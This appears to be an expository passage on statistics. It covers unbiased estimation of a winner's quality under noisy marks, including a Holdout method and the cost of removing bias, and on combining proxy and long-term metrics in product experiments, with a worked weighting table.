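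Shah and Li studied how to estimate the winner's quality when nobody can obtain a fresh mark. They prove that if each essay has k marks, and nothing further is assumed about the errors, no calculation from those marks gives an unbiased estimate of the quality of a winner chosen by k or more marks, but an unbiased estimate is possible for a winner chosen by k − 1 marks. Their Holdout method leaves out one mark per essay, chooses a winner by the average of the others, and records the winner's left-out mark. It repeats this with each mark left out in turn and averages the recorded marks.

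Removing the bias makes the estimate less precise. With normal errors of variance σ², the worst-case mean squared error of the best unbiased method shrinks in proportion to σ²/√k, compared with σ²/k if some bias is acceptable. The difficult cases are near ties. For example, if two equally good essays have 100 marks each (k = 100), reporting the winner's average mark overstates its worth by 0.056σ on average, with a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.10σ. Holdout has no bias, but its typical error is 0.18σ. If scores are bounded and the number of marks used for selection stays fixed as k grows, the mean squared error again falls in proportion to 1/k.

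Fresh marks also have to be independent of the old ones. Suppose a fifth of the noisy examiner's error variance comes from errors he repeats whenever he marks the same essay, and the committee chooses by the average of four of his marks. Shah and Li's formula then implies that another mark from him will repeat, on average, half of the winner's overestimate. If the marker is biased, even a fresh mark estimates his opinion of the essay, which may differ from its worth.

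### Proxy metrics in experiments

Companies face a similar choice when they test product changes on randomly chosen users. They usually care about a long-term outcome, such as whether users stay, but it varies so much between users that a small test can give only a rough estimate of a change's effect on it. Short-term measures such as clicks are more precise, but they may improve after changes that do no lasting good.

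*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) combines several short-term metrics into one weighted proxy. As the number of users in the new test grows, the weights move towards metrics that are noisier but more strongly correlated with the long-term outcome. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) considers tests that measure the long-term goal itself along with more sensitive proxies. In an infinitely large test, all the weight should go to the goal.

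For example, suppose the effects of different changes on the goal have a variance of 1. With 1,000 users, a direct measurement of the effect has a noise variance of 3, and this variance is inversely proportional to the number of users. The proxy has negligible noise, but its error has a variance of 0.25 between changes, which adding users doesn't reduce. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average of the two measurements weights each in inverse proportion to its error variance.

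| Users in the test | Noise variance of the direct measurement | Weight on the direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 8% |
| 12,000 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1,200,000 | 0.0025 | 99% |

If the company could use only one measurement, the proxy would be better below 12,000 users and the direct measurement would be better above that. This reversal has a different cause from the one between the two examiners. Adding users repeats the measurement, which reduces the noise, while testing more changes and keeping the best one is selection. If all these quantities are normally distributed, adding users can change which measurement is better, but testing more changes cannot.

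*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* recommends that a company with a fixed number of users to divide among tests run more and smaller tests if its proxy is excellent, and fewer and larger ones if the proxy is poor.
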